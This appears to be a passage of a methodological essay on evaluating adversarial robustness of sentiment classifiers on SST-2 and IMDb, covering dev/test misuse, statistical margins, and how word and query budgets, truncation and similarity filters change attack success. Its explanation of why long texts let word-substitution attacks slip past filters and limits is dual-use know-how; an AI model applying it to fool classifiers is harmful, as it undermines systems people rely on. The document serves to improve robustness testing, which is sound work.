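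Before GLUE became the usual source, researchers used the splits as intended. *Assessing State-of-the-Art Sentiment Models on State-of-the-Art Sentiment Datasets* (2017) and *Cell-aware Stacked LSTMs for Modeling Sentences* (2018) both used the 872 sentences for validation and the 1,821 for testing. In at least one robustness paper, from 2019, Huang and colleagues also measured exact robust accuracy on the 1,821 test sentences. Researchers probably began testing on the development set because GLUE's version is easy to download. Even the copy that Hugging Face lists under the name of Stanford's language research group downloads GLUE's file.

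### Development and test scores for the same models

Wang and colleagues published both development and test scores for their baselines. They trained each model three times and reported the test score of the run with the best development score as the main result. The table gives SST-2 accuracy for six of the models. ELMo and CoVe are pretrained word representations, and the last three models turn a whole sentence into a vector.

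| Model | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | 87.5% | 85.9% |
| Bi-LSTM with CoVe | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| Bi-LSTM with ELMo | 91.5% | 90.2% |
| DisSent | 82.5% | 83.7% |
| InferSent | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| GenSen | 87.2% | 83.1% |

Of the 14 baselines with separate SST-2 results, ten scored higher on the development set than on the test set, and the average gap was 0.6 points. Choosing the best run by its development score could explain some of the gap, and the development sentences may also be slightly easier. The two sets still seem similar enough for most purposes.

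The substitution is much riskier for some other GLUE tasks. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same, the Bi-LSTM's F1 score was 82.0 on the development set and 61.4 on the test set. Wang and colleagues note that QQP's test set has a different mix of labels from its training set. On WNLI, a model that memorises training examples will get related development examples wrong. *EmbBERT* replaces every GLUE test set with the development set, which is harder to defend than doing so for SST-2 alone.

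Models can change rank between the development and test sentences even when the average gap between the two sets of scores is small. GenSen was 3.3 points ahead of InferSent on the development sentences but 2.0 points behind on the test sentences, so reporting only development scores would have put them in the wrong order.

### Choosing a model on the sentences that score it

Wang and colleagues could measure this gap because they had a second set of sentences that they had not used to choose the run. Researchers who use the development set both to choose a run and to test it cannot measure the gap.

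Zhao and Mao state in an appendix that they used early stopping, which ends training when the score on a chosen set stops improving, and selected the model with the best accuracy on the test set. For SST-2, that test set is the 872 sentences of the GLUE development set. They also report the best results of every method after a search over four batch sizes, three learning rates and, for some of the competing defences, extra settings. One of these defences, DisenIB, had two extra settings with five possible values each. If they tried every combination, they chose the published DisenIB from 300 versions.

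The highest of many scores on the development set is usually partly due to luck. The number of sentences a classifier gets right changes by a few from one training step to the next. It also changes with the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Researchers who pick the step or seed with the highest score are partly picking one that happened to do well on these sentences, and that advantage won't carry over to new sentences.

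A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose ten versions of a defended classifier all have a true robust accuracy of 40%, and any two of them give different results on a fifth of the 872 sentences. Their scores then differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points per version. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 1.6 points too high, and the highest of 100 about 2.7 points too high. The effect is smaller for clean accuracy, because good classifiers disagree on fewer sentences. If any two disagree on 4%, the highest of ten scores will be about 0.7 points too high on average.

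A defence can be set to different strengths, for example by changing the share of words it hides. Some settings really are better than others, and the development set is meant for choosing among them. But the best score on that set reflects some luck as well as real improvement, and separating the two requires sentences that weren't used to make the choice.

Selection distorts a comparison most when the search is uneven. If researchers try 100 versions of their own defence and one version of each competitor, theirs starts with a lead of almost three points even if it is no better. Zhao and Mao at least searched over settings for the competing methods too. Their defence kept 17.8% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 9.9% for the next best, and that gap is too large for this kind of luck to explain. They also seem to have selected models by accuracy on unaltered sentences, so selection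 probably inflated their clean scores more than their scores under attack.

### How far chance can move a score

Even if nobody has used the 872 sentences to choose anything, they are still only a sample. Another 872 sentences from similar reviews would give a slightly different score. For a score *p*, written as a fraction, on *n* examples, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

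With *p* = 0.94 and *n* = 872, the standard error is 0.0080 and the margin of error is about ±1.6 percentage points. Margins are wider for scores near 50%, so accuracy under attack is usually less certain than clean accuracy on the same sentences.

| Examples | Margin at 94% | Margin at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 IMDb reviews | 3.3 points | 6.8 points |
| 872 SST-2 development sentences | 1.6 points | 3.3 points |
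| 1,000 IMDb reviews | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 1,821 SST-2 test sentences | 1.1 points | 2.3 points |
| 25,000 IMDb reviews | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |

Attacking all 25,000 IMDb test reviews would give a very precise robustness score, but researchers rarely do this because each attack on a long review takes so many queries. Precision depends on the number of reviews attacked, so a score from 200 IMDb reviews is less certain than one from SST-2's small development set.

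Three defences in Zhao and Mao's results have accuracies of 8.3%, 8.7% and 9.9% on SST-2 under TextFooler, or about 72, 76 and 86 correctly classified sentences. The margin of error for scores of this size is nearly two points, so their order could easily change on new sentences. Gupta and colleagues report that their defence lowers clean accuracy on SST-2 by 0.5%, compared with 2.5% for the best existing defence. If these are percentage points, the losses are about four and 22 sentences.

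Subsamples also make papers harder to compare. If two research groups each draw their own 1,000 IMDb reviews and both get scores near 40%, the margin of error for the difference is about 4.3 points. Papers that use SST-2's development set are easier to compare because they all test on the same sentences.

These margins don't account for bias. If a team has already used the development set to pick the best of 100 versions, the margin surrounds a score that is too high.

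### Comparing two classifiers sentence by sentence

When two classifiers label the same sentences, checking whether their separate margins of error overlap ignores which sentences each one got wrong. Both will get the hardest sentences wrong and the easiest right, and those sentences don't help to tell the classifiers apart. A paired test uses only the sentences that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong.

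In the invented example below, classifier A survives an attack on 349 of the 872 sentences (40.0%) and classifier B on 375 (43.0%). The same scores can come from very different patterns of which sentences each classifier survives.

| Result on a sentence | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both survive | 329 | 212 |
| Only A survives | 20 | 137 |
| Only B survives | 46 | 163 |
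| Neither survives | 477 | 360 |

If the classifiers were equally robust, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for right-or-wrong answers, calculates how often chance would then produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed. A split at least as uneven as 46 to 20 would occur about 0.2% of the time, so B is almost certainly better on sentences of this kind. For 163 to 137, the figure is about 15%, which is weak evidence of a difference.

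Readers can't run this test on two published percentages. They need a file of per-sentence results, which would be easy to publish. For example, Zhao and Mao report that their defence raised accuracy under TextBugger from 28.2% to 30.0% on SST-2. That is a net gain of about 16 sentences, and whether it is convincing depends on how many predictions changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

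Some ways of reporting scores make it harder to compare two models sentence by sentence. Gupta and colleagues define adversarial accuracy as 100% minus the attack success rate, which counts only sentences the model classified correctly before the attack. The scores of two models with different clean accuracy therefore cover partly different sentences. Robust accuracy over all 872 development sentences avoids this problem.

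A paired test can also miss a real improvement. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects a difference of a given size. Card and colleagues (2020) argued in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that experiments with too little power are common in natural language processing research, and that several GLUE test sets are too small for most comparisons between leading models.

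Suppose a new defence produces a true gain of three points in robust accuracy on SST-2, and the old and new classifiers disagree on a fifth of the sentences. With the development set's 872 sentences, a paired test at the usual 5% level would detect the improvement only about half the time. The measured gain would have to be about three points or more to be significant, so significant results would overstate the improvement on average. For a true one-point gain in clean accuracy with 5% disagreement, the test would detect the improvement about 26% of the time on the development set and 48% of the time on the 1,821 test sentences.

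A small *p*-value for the difference between two trained classifiers doesn't show that one training method is better, because another random seed might reverse the result. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge et al., 2020) reports substantial differences in performance when BERT is fine-tuned many times on GLUE tasks, including SST-2, with only the random seeds changed. A claim about a method therefore needs several training runs of each method, as well as enough sentences. It should be based on the average and spread of those runs, because reporting only the best seed brings back the selection problem.

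### Other sentences to test on

The simplest remedy is to choose settings on the 872 development sentences and report results on Stanford's labelled test set, as Socher and colleagues did. This requires no new labels or retraining, and it more than doubles the number of test sentences. Attacks would take about twice as long, but SST-2 sentences are short. A model already tuned on the development set can also get a fair final score this way, provided nobody adjusts it afterwards.

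Researchers would need to match the Stanford sentences to the classifier's training format, including lower case and separated punctuation, because formatting differences could otherwise cause some of the errors. The Stanford test labels have been public since 2013, so using this test set doesn't solve the contamination problem for large language models. Hiding the labels in GLUE's copy doesn't solve it either if the sentences are the same.

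Ready-made copies of SST-2 need checking before use. SetFit's *sst2* on Hugging Face has about 6,920 training rows, 872 validation rows and 1,820 test rows, which match the treebank's sizes after rounding. The description of another Hugging Face version has a warning against comparing scores on it with results on GLUE's SST-2. The label column shows whether the test rows have real labels.

The other remedy is to hold back part of the training data for choosing settings and keep the 872 sentences for the final score. This makes new results easier to compare with the many older ones on those sentences. However, researchers can't split the training file at random by row, because pieces of the same sentence would be in both parts.

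A random sample of rows would also include fragments, which are the wrong kind of text. Gupta and colleagues report an average length of 9.4 words for SST-2 texts and 21.6 for MR texts, although both datasets come from the same review snippets. The SST-2 average is presumably lower because it includes the fragments. An attacker who may change 10% of the words can change very little in a four-word fragment.

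The split should therefore start from whole sentences. A researcher could set aside 900 of the 6,920 two-class training sentences and then delete every training row that comes only from those 900. GLUE's file doesn't record which sentence a phrase came from, so the researcher would have to go back to Stanford's trees or search for each phrase in the held-out sentences. Common words such as "funny" can stay, because they also appear in other training sentences. This leaves about 13% fewer sentences for training, but researchers can add them back for a final training run once they have fixed the settings.

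This second approach doesn't work with a classifier already trained on the full file. Zhao and Mao, for instance, generated attacked training texts using a ready-made SST-2 model from TextAttack, an open-source collection of attacks. Such a model has probably seen the held-out sentences, so its results on them would be too good. Stanford's test set is the better choice for ready-made models.

Neither remedy removes the effect of many research groups using the same sentences for years. A defence that happens to suit the 872 development sentences is more likely to be published and imitated. Nobody seems to have measured how large this effect is for SST-2, but a defence would be more convincing if it did equally well on the less familiar test sentences.

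### The opposite gap in IMDb

IMDb has public test labels but no official development set. Researchers can misuse the test reviews to choose a training step or the strength of a defence, though the lack of a development set doesn't force them to.

A paper on IMDb should therefore state where its development reviews came from. A random tenth of the training set would give 2,500 reviews, but reviews of the same film could then appear in both the training and development sets. A new development set should share no films with the remaining training data, just as Maas and colleagues kept the films in the test set separate. Splitting reviews of one film between the two sets is roughly like splitting fragments of one sentence in SST-2, although the reviews overlap much less in wording.

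IMDb is large enough to make a fair test easy. A team that can attack only 1,000 test reviews for its final result can tune the defence on held-out training reviews and draw the 1,000 afterwards. Since every review has its own file name, the team can also publish a list of the reviews it used, so the next group can attack the same ones and run a paired test.

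## Comparing results on short sentences and long reviews

A classifier that keeps 20% accuracy on SST-2 and 30% on IMDb under the same attack isn't necessarily more robust on IMDb, because an IMDb review is about twelve times as long as an SST-2 sentence. Length affects how many words an attacker may change, how many queries the search needs, and how strict a similarity filter is in practice. Some of these effects favour the attacker and others favour the classifier, so either dataset can look easier to attack, depending on the settings.

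### How long the texts are

Published average sentence lengths for SST-2 differ by a factor of about two. Zhao and Mao give 8 words and Gupta and colleagues give 9.4, while Ravuru and Srivastava give 19 tokens. *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?* (Chen and Ji, 2022), which tests defences on both datasets, also gives 19.

The low figures almost certainly come from averaging the rows of GLUE's training file, fragments included. Zhao and Mao list 67,000 training items next to their average of 8, and Chen and Ji list the 6,920 whole sentences next to their average of 19. Potts's count of the treebank's nodes gives an independent check. A tree with *n* tokens has 2*n* − 1 nodes, so the 8,544 five-class training trees, with 318,582 nodes in total, must contain

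(318,582 + 8,544) / 2 = 163,563 tokens

or 19.1 per sentence. For all the rows in GLUE's file to average 8, the fragments would have to average about 6.7 tokens. That is plausible, because Socher and colleagues found that whole sentences are in the majority only among phrases of 20 words or more.

The difference matters because attacks normally use whole sentences from the development or test set. If an attack changes 15% of the words, a reader who assumes eight words per sentence will think it changed about one word, when it changed nearly three. Gidatkar and colleagues report an average of 8.7 words per text in their experiment, so they may have attacked training fragments.

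The average IMDb review is 215 words long in Jin and colleagues, 231 tokens in Ravuru and Srivastava, and 268 in Chen and Ji, probably because the papers split the text into tokens differently. MR, which many attack papers use instead of SST-2, averages about 20 words per example. The calculations below use 19 words for SST-2 and 231 for IMDb.

### Two words or ten per cent

A perturbation budget can limit either the number of changed words or their share of the text. A two-word limit and a 10% limit allow about the same number of changes in an average SST-2 sentence, but the 10% limit allows far more in an average IMDb review.

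| Budget | 19-word sentence | 231-word review |
|---|---|---|
| Two words, as a share of the text | 10.5% | 0.9% |
| 10% of the text, in words | 2 | 23 |
| Altered versions with up to two changes | 11,096 | 1.7 million |
| Altered versions with up to 10% changed | 11,096 | about 10⁵² |

The last two rows assume that every word has eight permitted substitutes. For a text of *n* words and up to *k* changes, the number of altered versions is then

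sum over *j* from 1 to *k* of C(*n*, *j*) × 8ʲ

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* words out of *n*. For the sentence, this gives 19 × 8 = 152 versions with one change and 171 × 64 = 10,944 with two.

Researchers could check all 11,096 versions of the sentence, but a search that tries a thousand of a review's 10⁵² versions leaves almost all of them untested. A measured score on IMDb could therefore be much further above the true robust accuracy than a score on SST-2 at the same perturbation rate.

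Guarantees that cover a fixed number of words have the same problem. A guarantee against one changed word covers changes to about 5% of the words in an average SST-2 sentence, but less than 0.5% of those in an average IMDb review.

### An illustration with points

A simple model shows why the type of budget matters. Suppose a classifier gives each word points, adds them up, and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. A sentence of praise has 19 words. One is worth +3, three are worth +1 each, one is worth −1 and fourteen are worth nothing, for a total of +5. A sentence of complaint has the same points with the signs reversed, and a sentence about the plot has no points. Replacing a word removes its points, and the attacker starts with the words that add most to the positive total.

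The table compares one sentence of praise with three invented reviews of twelve sentences, or 228 words, each.

| Text | Total at the start | After 2 changes | After changing 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence of praise | +5 | +1 | +1 |
| Twelve sentences of praise | +60 | +54 | +13 |
| Six of praise, six about the plot | +30 | +24 | −5 |
| Eight of praise, four of complaint | +20 | +14 | −19 |

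With a limit of two words, every review is much safer than the single sentence. With a limit of 10% of the words, the review that contains only praise is about as safe as the sentence, since the attacker removes 78% of its points and 80% of the sentence's. But the attacker flips the predictions for the other two reviews. Their plot summary and complaints make them longer, so the attacker may change more words, and can use all of those changes on the words of praise.

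Real classifiers, especially BERT, do more than add up words, but the additive model is consistent with the remark by Socher and colleagues that classifiers which ignore word order can work well on long documents by relying on a few strong words. If a classifier labels a 231-word review correctly mainly because of five or six such words, an attacker who can change 23 words can replace all of them. A classifier can therefore have high clean accuracy on IMDb but very low accuracy when the attacker may change up to a fixed percentage of the words.

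### How many words TextFooler changed

Jin and colleagues report the share of words that TextFooler changed. Multiplying this share by the average text length gives the approximate number of words changed, which grew with length.

| Attacked model | MR: words changed | MR: queries | IMDb: words changed | IMDb: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 14.3%, about 3 | 123 | 3.5%, about 8 | 524 |
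| LSTM | 14.9%, about 3 | 126 | 5.1%, about 11 | 666 |
| BERT | 16.7%, about 3 | 166 | 6.1%, about 13 | 1,134 |

IMDb reviews are almost eleven times as long as MR snippets, but TextFooler changed only about four times as many words in them when attacking BERT. The IMDb attacks therefore look much smaller as a share of the text but much larger as a word count, so a paper that reports only one of these numbers gives a misleading comparison.

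Jin and colleagues set no limit on the number of changed words, and BERT's accuracy under attack was similar on MR and IMDb. A limit would probably have made the two accuracies differ, and the same classifiers could look more robust on short texts or on long ones depending only on the limit chosen. A cap of 10% would allow two changes in a typical MR snippet, fewer than the average attack on BERT needed, but 21 in a typical IMDb review, which is more than enough. A cap of five words would stop most of the IMDb attacks but few of those on MR.

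### How far 100 queries go

TextFooler's ranking step alone uses one query per word, or about 20 for an MR snippet and 215 for an average IMDb review. A fixed query limit therefore protects long texts, even if the classifier would fail as soon as the attack started replacing words.

A comparison in *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The paper tested attacks on BERT with 500 examples from each dataset, allowing 100 queries for attacks that search by querying the target and ten for attacks that search on other models.

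| Attack | Queries allowed | Success on MR | Success on IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 100 | 47.1% | 7.1% |
| TextBugger | 100 | 45.9% | 13.6% |
| BBA | 100 | 61.7% | 45.4% |
| Ensemble | 10 | 19.1% | 37.4% |
| SEP-Attack | 10 | 70.2% | 99.1% |

With 100 queries, TextFooler can rank the words of an MR snippet and still test about 80 replacements. On an average IMDb review, it runs out of queries before it has ranked half the words. Its 7.1% success rate on IMDb probably came mostly from unusually short reviews. BBA uses the results of earlier queries to choose the next one, and its success rate fell much less on the longer texts.

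SEP-Attack avoids the limit by searching on four of the attacker's own models. To attack BERT, Liu and colleagues used ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network. The program weights these four models in several different ways, and each weighting produces different altered texts. It changes more words than the budget permits and then undoes the least useful changes. Finally, it picks ten candidates that seem likely to fool an unfamiliar model and sends only those to BERT.

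The limit on changed words was apparently 15%, or about 3 words in an MR snippet and 32 in an average IMDb review. The extra changes allowed on IMDb probably explain much of the 99.1% success rate. Attacking long texts also takes longer, although the computation runs on the attacker's own computers. On two other datasets, SEP-Attack took 20.6 seconds where texts averaged 43 words and 245.4 seconds where they averaged 152.

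BERT appears far more robust on IMDb than on MR in the TextFooler row but less robust on IMDb in the SEP-Attack row, because the results depend on the attack as well as the model. Liu and colleagues correctly point out that SEP-Attack performs better with a tenth of the queries, but it also makes an unknown and probably very large number of queries to its own four models. The comparison is useful for a service that limits or charges for requests, but much less useful for estimating what an attacker could achieve with more queries.

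A tight query limit can also hide the effect of a defence. Liu and colleagues trained another BERT on texts altered by HotFlip and attacked it in the same way. On IMDb, SEP-Attack's success rate fell from 99.1% against the ordinary BERT to 85.4% against the new one. TextFooler's rate was about the same for both, at 7.1% and 7.6%, because its 100-query limit stopped it too early to reveal the difference.

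### Query limits that grow with the text

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sets different query limits for each dataset, based on the average number of queries TextFooler needed. The table shows TextFooler's success rates against BERT under the three limits.

| Limit | MR | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 13.7% with 50 queries | 40.3% with 400 |
| Middle | 51.9% with 100 queries | 66.0% with 700 |
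| Largest | 73.2% with 150 queries | 75.0% with 1,000 |

The MR result at 100 queries is close to the 47.1% in Liu and colleagues' test. On IMDb, though, the success rate with 400 queries is well above the 7.1% that TextFooler achieved with 100. At the largest query limits, the results on the two datasets are almost the same.

The gap at the smallest limit shows that scaling the limit to the average number of queries doesn't make the test equally hard on both datasets. After ranking the words, TextFooler has about 30 queries left for an MR snippet and about 185 for an IMDb review. Each word can have up to 50 substitutes, so 30 queries may not be enough to try every substitute for even one word, while 185 can be enough for three or four words. Li and colleagues' 2021 benchmark of defences instead allowed 50 queries per word, which gives 950 queries for a 19-word sentence and 11,550 for a 231-word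 review. That is enough for TextFooler to finish on almost any text.

BERT's clean accuracy on MR is suspiciously high in both 2026 papers. Liu and colleagues reported 96.7%, and Guo and colleagues' success rates are all consistent with 482 correctly classified snippets out of 500, or 96.4%. Earlier, Jin and colleagues had reported about 86% for BERT on the same data, and Yoo and Qi about 85%. Some of the test snippets may have been in the training data. Researchers have to split MR themselves, so it is easy to introduce this overlap by mistake, especially with ready-made models like the ones Guo and colleagues took from TextAttack. The overlap would affect the comparison with IMDb, because a model may resist attacks better on texts it has already seen.

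The IMDb sample in Guo and colleagues' table also seems to be smaller than stated. They say they drew 500 reviews, but all nine of their IMDb success rates correspond to whole numbers out of 268. Excluding misclassified reviews would not explain the gap, because a BERT with normal accuracy would classify about 450 of 500 correctly. If they also left out other reviews, mostly the longest ones, the average effort needed to attack an IMDb review would look too low. Chance could also move a success rate of 75% on 268 reviews by about five points either way, which could account for the small difference between the datasets at the largest limit.

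### Similarity filters and human readers

Filters that compare the vectors of the original and altered texts become weaker as the text gets longer. If a text's vector were the average of its word vectors, replacing one word in a 231-word review would move the vector about a twelfth as far as replacing one in a 19-word sentence. Researchers' encoders are more complicated, but their scores follow the same pattern.

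When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT with TextFooler, the average similarity between original and altered texts was 0.65 on MR and 0.86 on IMDb, even though TextFooler changed about ten more words in an IMDb review. Guo and colleagues report 0.85 and 0.97 for TextFooler at the largest query limit. Li and colleagues, who built TextBugger, found that longer documents often needed more changes but their similarity scores did not fall. They attribute this to the richer meaning of long texts and the small share of words changed.

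A high similarity score for a whole review doesn't show that each edited sentence kept its meaning. Changing "I loved it" to "I tolerated it" alters that sentence equally in a short text or a long one, but a filter that scores the whole text may not reject the edit in a long review. A fairer filter would compare a fixed-length window around each edit, perhaps 15 words, and apply the same threshold to both datasets. Researchers could still report whole-text similarity separately.

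For sentiment, though, the surrounding text does protect the label. Guo and colleagues altered 50 texts from each dataset with five attacks, at the middle of the study's query limits, and asked ten volunteers to judge the altered texts. These attacks use only the classifier's predicted label, not its confidence scores. For texts made by LBA, the group's own attack, the volunteers chose the original label 70.4% of the time on MR and 90.6% on IMDb. LBA had changed about 12% of the words in its MR texts and 4% in its IMDb texts.

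Guo and colleagues also had GPT-4o label texts before and after LBA changed them under the smallest query limit. On MR, GPT-4o's agreement with the original labels fell from 91.5% to 66.2%. On IMDb, it fell only from 93.3% to 91.9%. An attack can also make a language model mislabel a text, but the volunteers' answers show a similar gap between the datasets.

Attacks that change a text's correct label can reverse a comparison of success rates. LBA succeeded on 93.6% of MR snippets and 88.8% of IMDb reviews at the middle limit, so MR looks easier to attack. If the volunteers' agreement is a fair estimate of how many texts kept their label, about 66% of MR snippets and 80% of IMDb reviews were attacked successfully without changing the correct label. These numbers are rough because there were only 50 originals per dataset, but the gap in the volunteers' agreement is large enough to matter. The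 same success rate probably includes more changed labels on SST-2 than on IMDb.

HLA, a genetic search attack and the weakest of the five, is an exception. The volunteers agreed with the original label of its altered texts only 62.8% of the time on MR and 64.4% on IMDb. HLA changed about 20% of the words in an IMDb review, or 43 words, and length helps preserve a review's label only if the attack changes a small share of the words.

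### Reviews that the classifier doesn't read to the end

Classifiers often have a maximum input length. BERT can process at most 512 word pieces at once, and researchers often set a lower limit to save time. For training, Chen and Ji cut or padded texts to 50 tokens for SST-2 and 250 for IMDb. The SST-2 limit affects few sentences, but the average IMDb review in their table has 268 tokens, so the IMDb limit must have cut off the ends of many reviews.

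If the same limit applies during an attack, edits past the cut-off don't affect the prediction. In a 400-word review with a limit of 250 words, TextFooler would use 150 ranking queries on deleting words past the cut-off. Deleting a word before the cut-off moves the 251st word into the classifier's input, so the change in the score partly reflects the new word.

The cut-off can also let an attacker change more than the stated percentage of the classifier's input. A limit of 10% allows 40 changes in the 400-word review. If the attacker makes all of them in the first 250 words, 16% of the words the classifier processes are changed.

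The label may also depend on the part of the review that is cut off. If a reviewer describes the plot for 300 words and gives a clear verdict in the last line, a classifier that processes only the first 250 words has to predict the label without the verdict. An attack may easily flip that prediction, which shows little about how the classifier handles opinions in the text it does process.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by shortening each review first, calculating the budget from the shortened text, and attacking only that text. Alzantot and colleagues did something similar when they cut IMDb reviews to 100 words. The score then applies only to the openings of the reviews, and researchers should check whether those openings still support the label.

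### Do methods keep their rank?

Even if scores on SST-2 and IMDb aren't directly comparable, the same method might still do better on both. Chen and Ji's results allow a partial check. They trained four kinds of model in three ways: on ordinary data, with adversarial training, and with their own method, FLAT. FLAT is a form of adversarial training that also trains the model to give a word and its replacement similar importance. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler. Unlike most of the papers discussed earlier, Chen and Ji used SST-2's labelled test set.

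| Model | SST-2: ordinary | SST-2: adversarial | SST-2: FLAT | IMDb: ordinary | IMDb: adversarial | IMDb: FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5.1% | 12.4% | 17.8% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 31.4% |
| Convolutional network | 2.0% | 2.5% | 37.1% | 3.7% | 16.0% | 32.6% |
| BERT | 4.7% | 5.6% | 12.4% | 3.8% | 23.3% | 28.4% |
| DeBERTa | 5.2% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 2.8% | 8.4% | 24.6% |

In each row, adversarial training beats ordinary training on both datasets, and FLAT beats adversarial training. The same holds under PWWS, the other attack Chen and Ji used. This is good evidence that a defence that helps a model on one dataset will often help it on the other.

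However, the size of the benefit differs between short sentences and long reviews. Adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under attack by less than one point on SST-2 and by more than 19 points on IMDb. Yoo and Qi's defence also helped BERT much more on IMDb than on MR. Results from IMDb alone may therefore overstate how well a defence would work on single sentences.

The ranking of the models is less stable. With ordinary training, four of the six pairs of models change order between the datasets. Some of these reversals mean little, because DeBERTa, the LSTM and BERT are within half a point (about nine sentences) of each other on SST-2. But the LSTM is clearly ahead of the convolutional network on SST-2 and clearly behind it on IMDb. With FLAT, all four models rank in the same order on both datasets, although the convolutional network's lead shrinks from 19 points to about one.

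These are single training runs, so another random seed could change some of the ranks. In each round of adversarial training, Chen and Ji attacked all 6,920 SST-2 training sentences but only a random 10,000 of the 20,000 IMDb training reviews. They also removed rare words from the IMDb vocabulary but kept them for SST-2. Either difference could affect some models more than others, regardless of text length.

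### Why two datasets can't isolate length

Chen and Ji noticed that most of their undefended models were least accurate under attack on IMDb, and suspected that longer texts make it easier to find a successful attack. The results on their other two datasets don't fit such a simple rule.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Number of classes | Ordinary BERT under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (questions) | 10 | 6 | 37.6% |
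| SST-2 | 19 | 2 | 4.7% |
| AG News | 32 | 4 | 11.8% |
| IMDb | 268 | 2 | 3.8% |

AG News has longer texts than SST-2, but BERT kept more than twice as much accuracy on it. The longest texts in Jin and colleagues' experiments were fake and genuine news articles, which averaged 885 words. BERT kept 19.3% accuracy on them, more than on any of the four classification datasets with shorter texts. The type of task seems to matter at least as much as length. For example, a text may contain many clues to its topic that are hard to replace with synonyms.

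SST-2 and IMDb share the same task and number of classes, but they differ in type of author and source of labels as well as text length. These differences also affect tests that train on one dataset and evaluate on the other. Adding more sentiment datasets would help isolate the effect of length only if some of them had long texts from experts or short texts from the public.

Li and colleagues studied length more directly by using TextBugger to attack sentiment services run by Google, IBM and Microsoft with documents of different lengths, up to 200 words. Length had little effect on the success rate, but on longer documents the attacks changed Google's and IBM's confidence scores less. As the documents grew, TextBugger changed more words when attacking IBM's and Microsoft's services, but about the same number when attacking Google's.

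Comparing whole datasets would have suggested that length has a larger effect. Against Google's service, TextBugger succeeded on 86.9% of MR snippets and 70.1% of IMDb reviews. If length made little difference, most of that 17-point gap must have another cause. TextBugger's success rate was higher on MR for four of the ten services and models that Li and colleagues attacked in this way, and higher on IMDb for the other six.

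This study is limited as evidence about SST-2 and IMDb. TextBugger had no cap on the number of changed words or queries, only a minimum similarity of 0.8, which is easier to meet with a long text. Its success rates against IBM's and Microsoft's services were close to 100% on both datasets, so length could make little difference there. If the short documents came mostly from MR and the long ones from IMDb, they would also have differed in source as well as length.

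### Experiments that could separate length

The easiest improvement would be to group IMDb reviews by length and run the same attack on the same classifier for each group. All the texts would then have the same kind of author and label. Longer reviews might still contain more plot summary or more mixed opinions, so researchers should also compare reviews that have the same star rating and that the classifier scored with similar confidence before the attack. This wouldn't require new data or training.

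Shortening the same reviews would give better control. Researchers could cut a 200-word review to 100, 50 and 20 words by removing whole sentences, ask readers to label each version, and keep only reviews whose label stayed the same at every length. All versions of a review would have the same author and film, but a version with only the strongest sentences might be easier to classify than the full review.

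Researchers could also lengthen SST-2 sentences by adding neutral sentences about the plot. The points model above predicts that this would make attacks much easier under a percentage limit, but leave them about as hard as before under a two-word limit. If adding the plot sentences alone lowered clean accuracy, the classifier would have a problem with unfamiliar text, and the attack results would be harder to interpret.

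A single budget isn't enough for any of these experiments. Guo and colleagues report results at three query limits, and both their paper and the one by Liu and colleagues chart some results over a wider range. No published study seems to chart such curves for groups of IMDb reviews of different lengths, or to vary the limits on words and queries separately.

Such curves need not take much extra computation. With a search like TextFooler, researchers can run one attack with generous limits and record how many words it had changed and how many queries it had used when the label flipped. If a 200-word review flips after six changes and 480 queries, the attack succeeds on that review under any limits at least that high and fails if either limit is lower. The same records give accuracy at two words, at 10% of the text and at 100 queries. Attacks such as SEP-Attack need a separate run for each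 limit because their search depends on the permitted number of changes.

The curves would also show when the ranking of two defences depends on the chosen limit. One defence might be better up to five changed words and another from ten words upwards, but a table with a single limit would show only one of these rankings.
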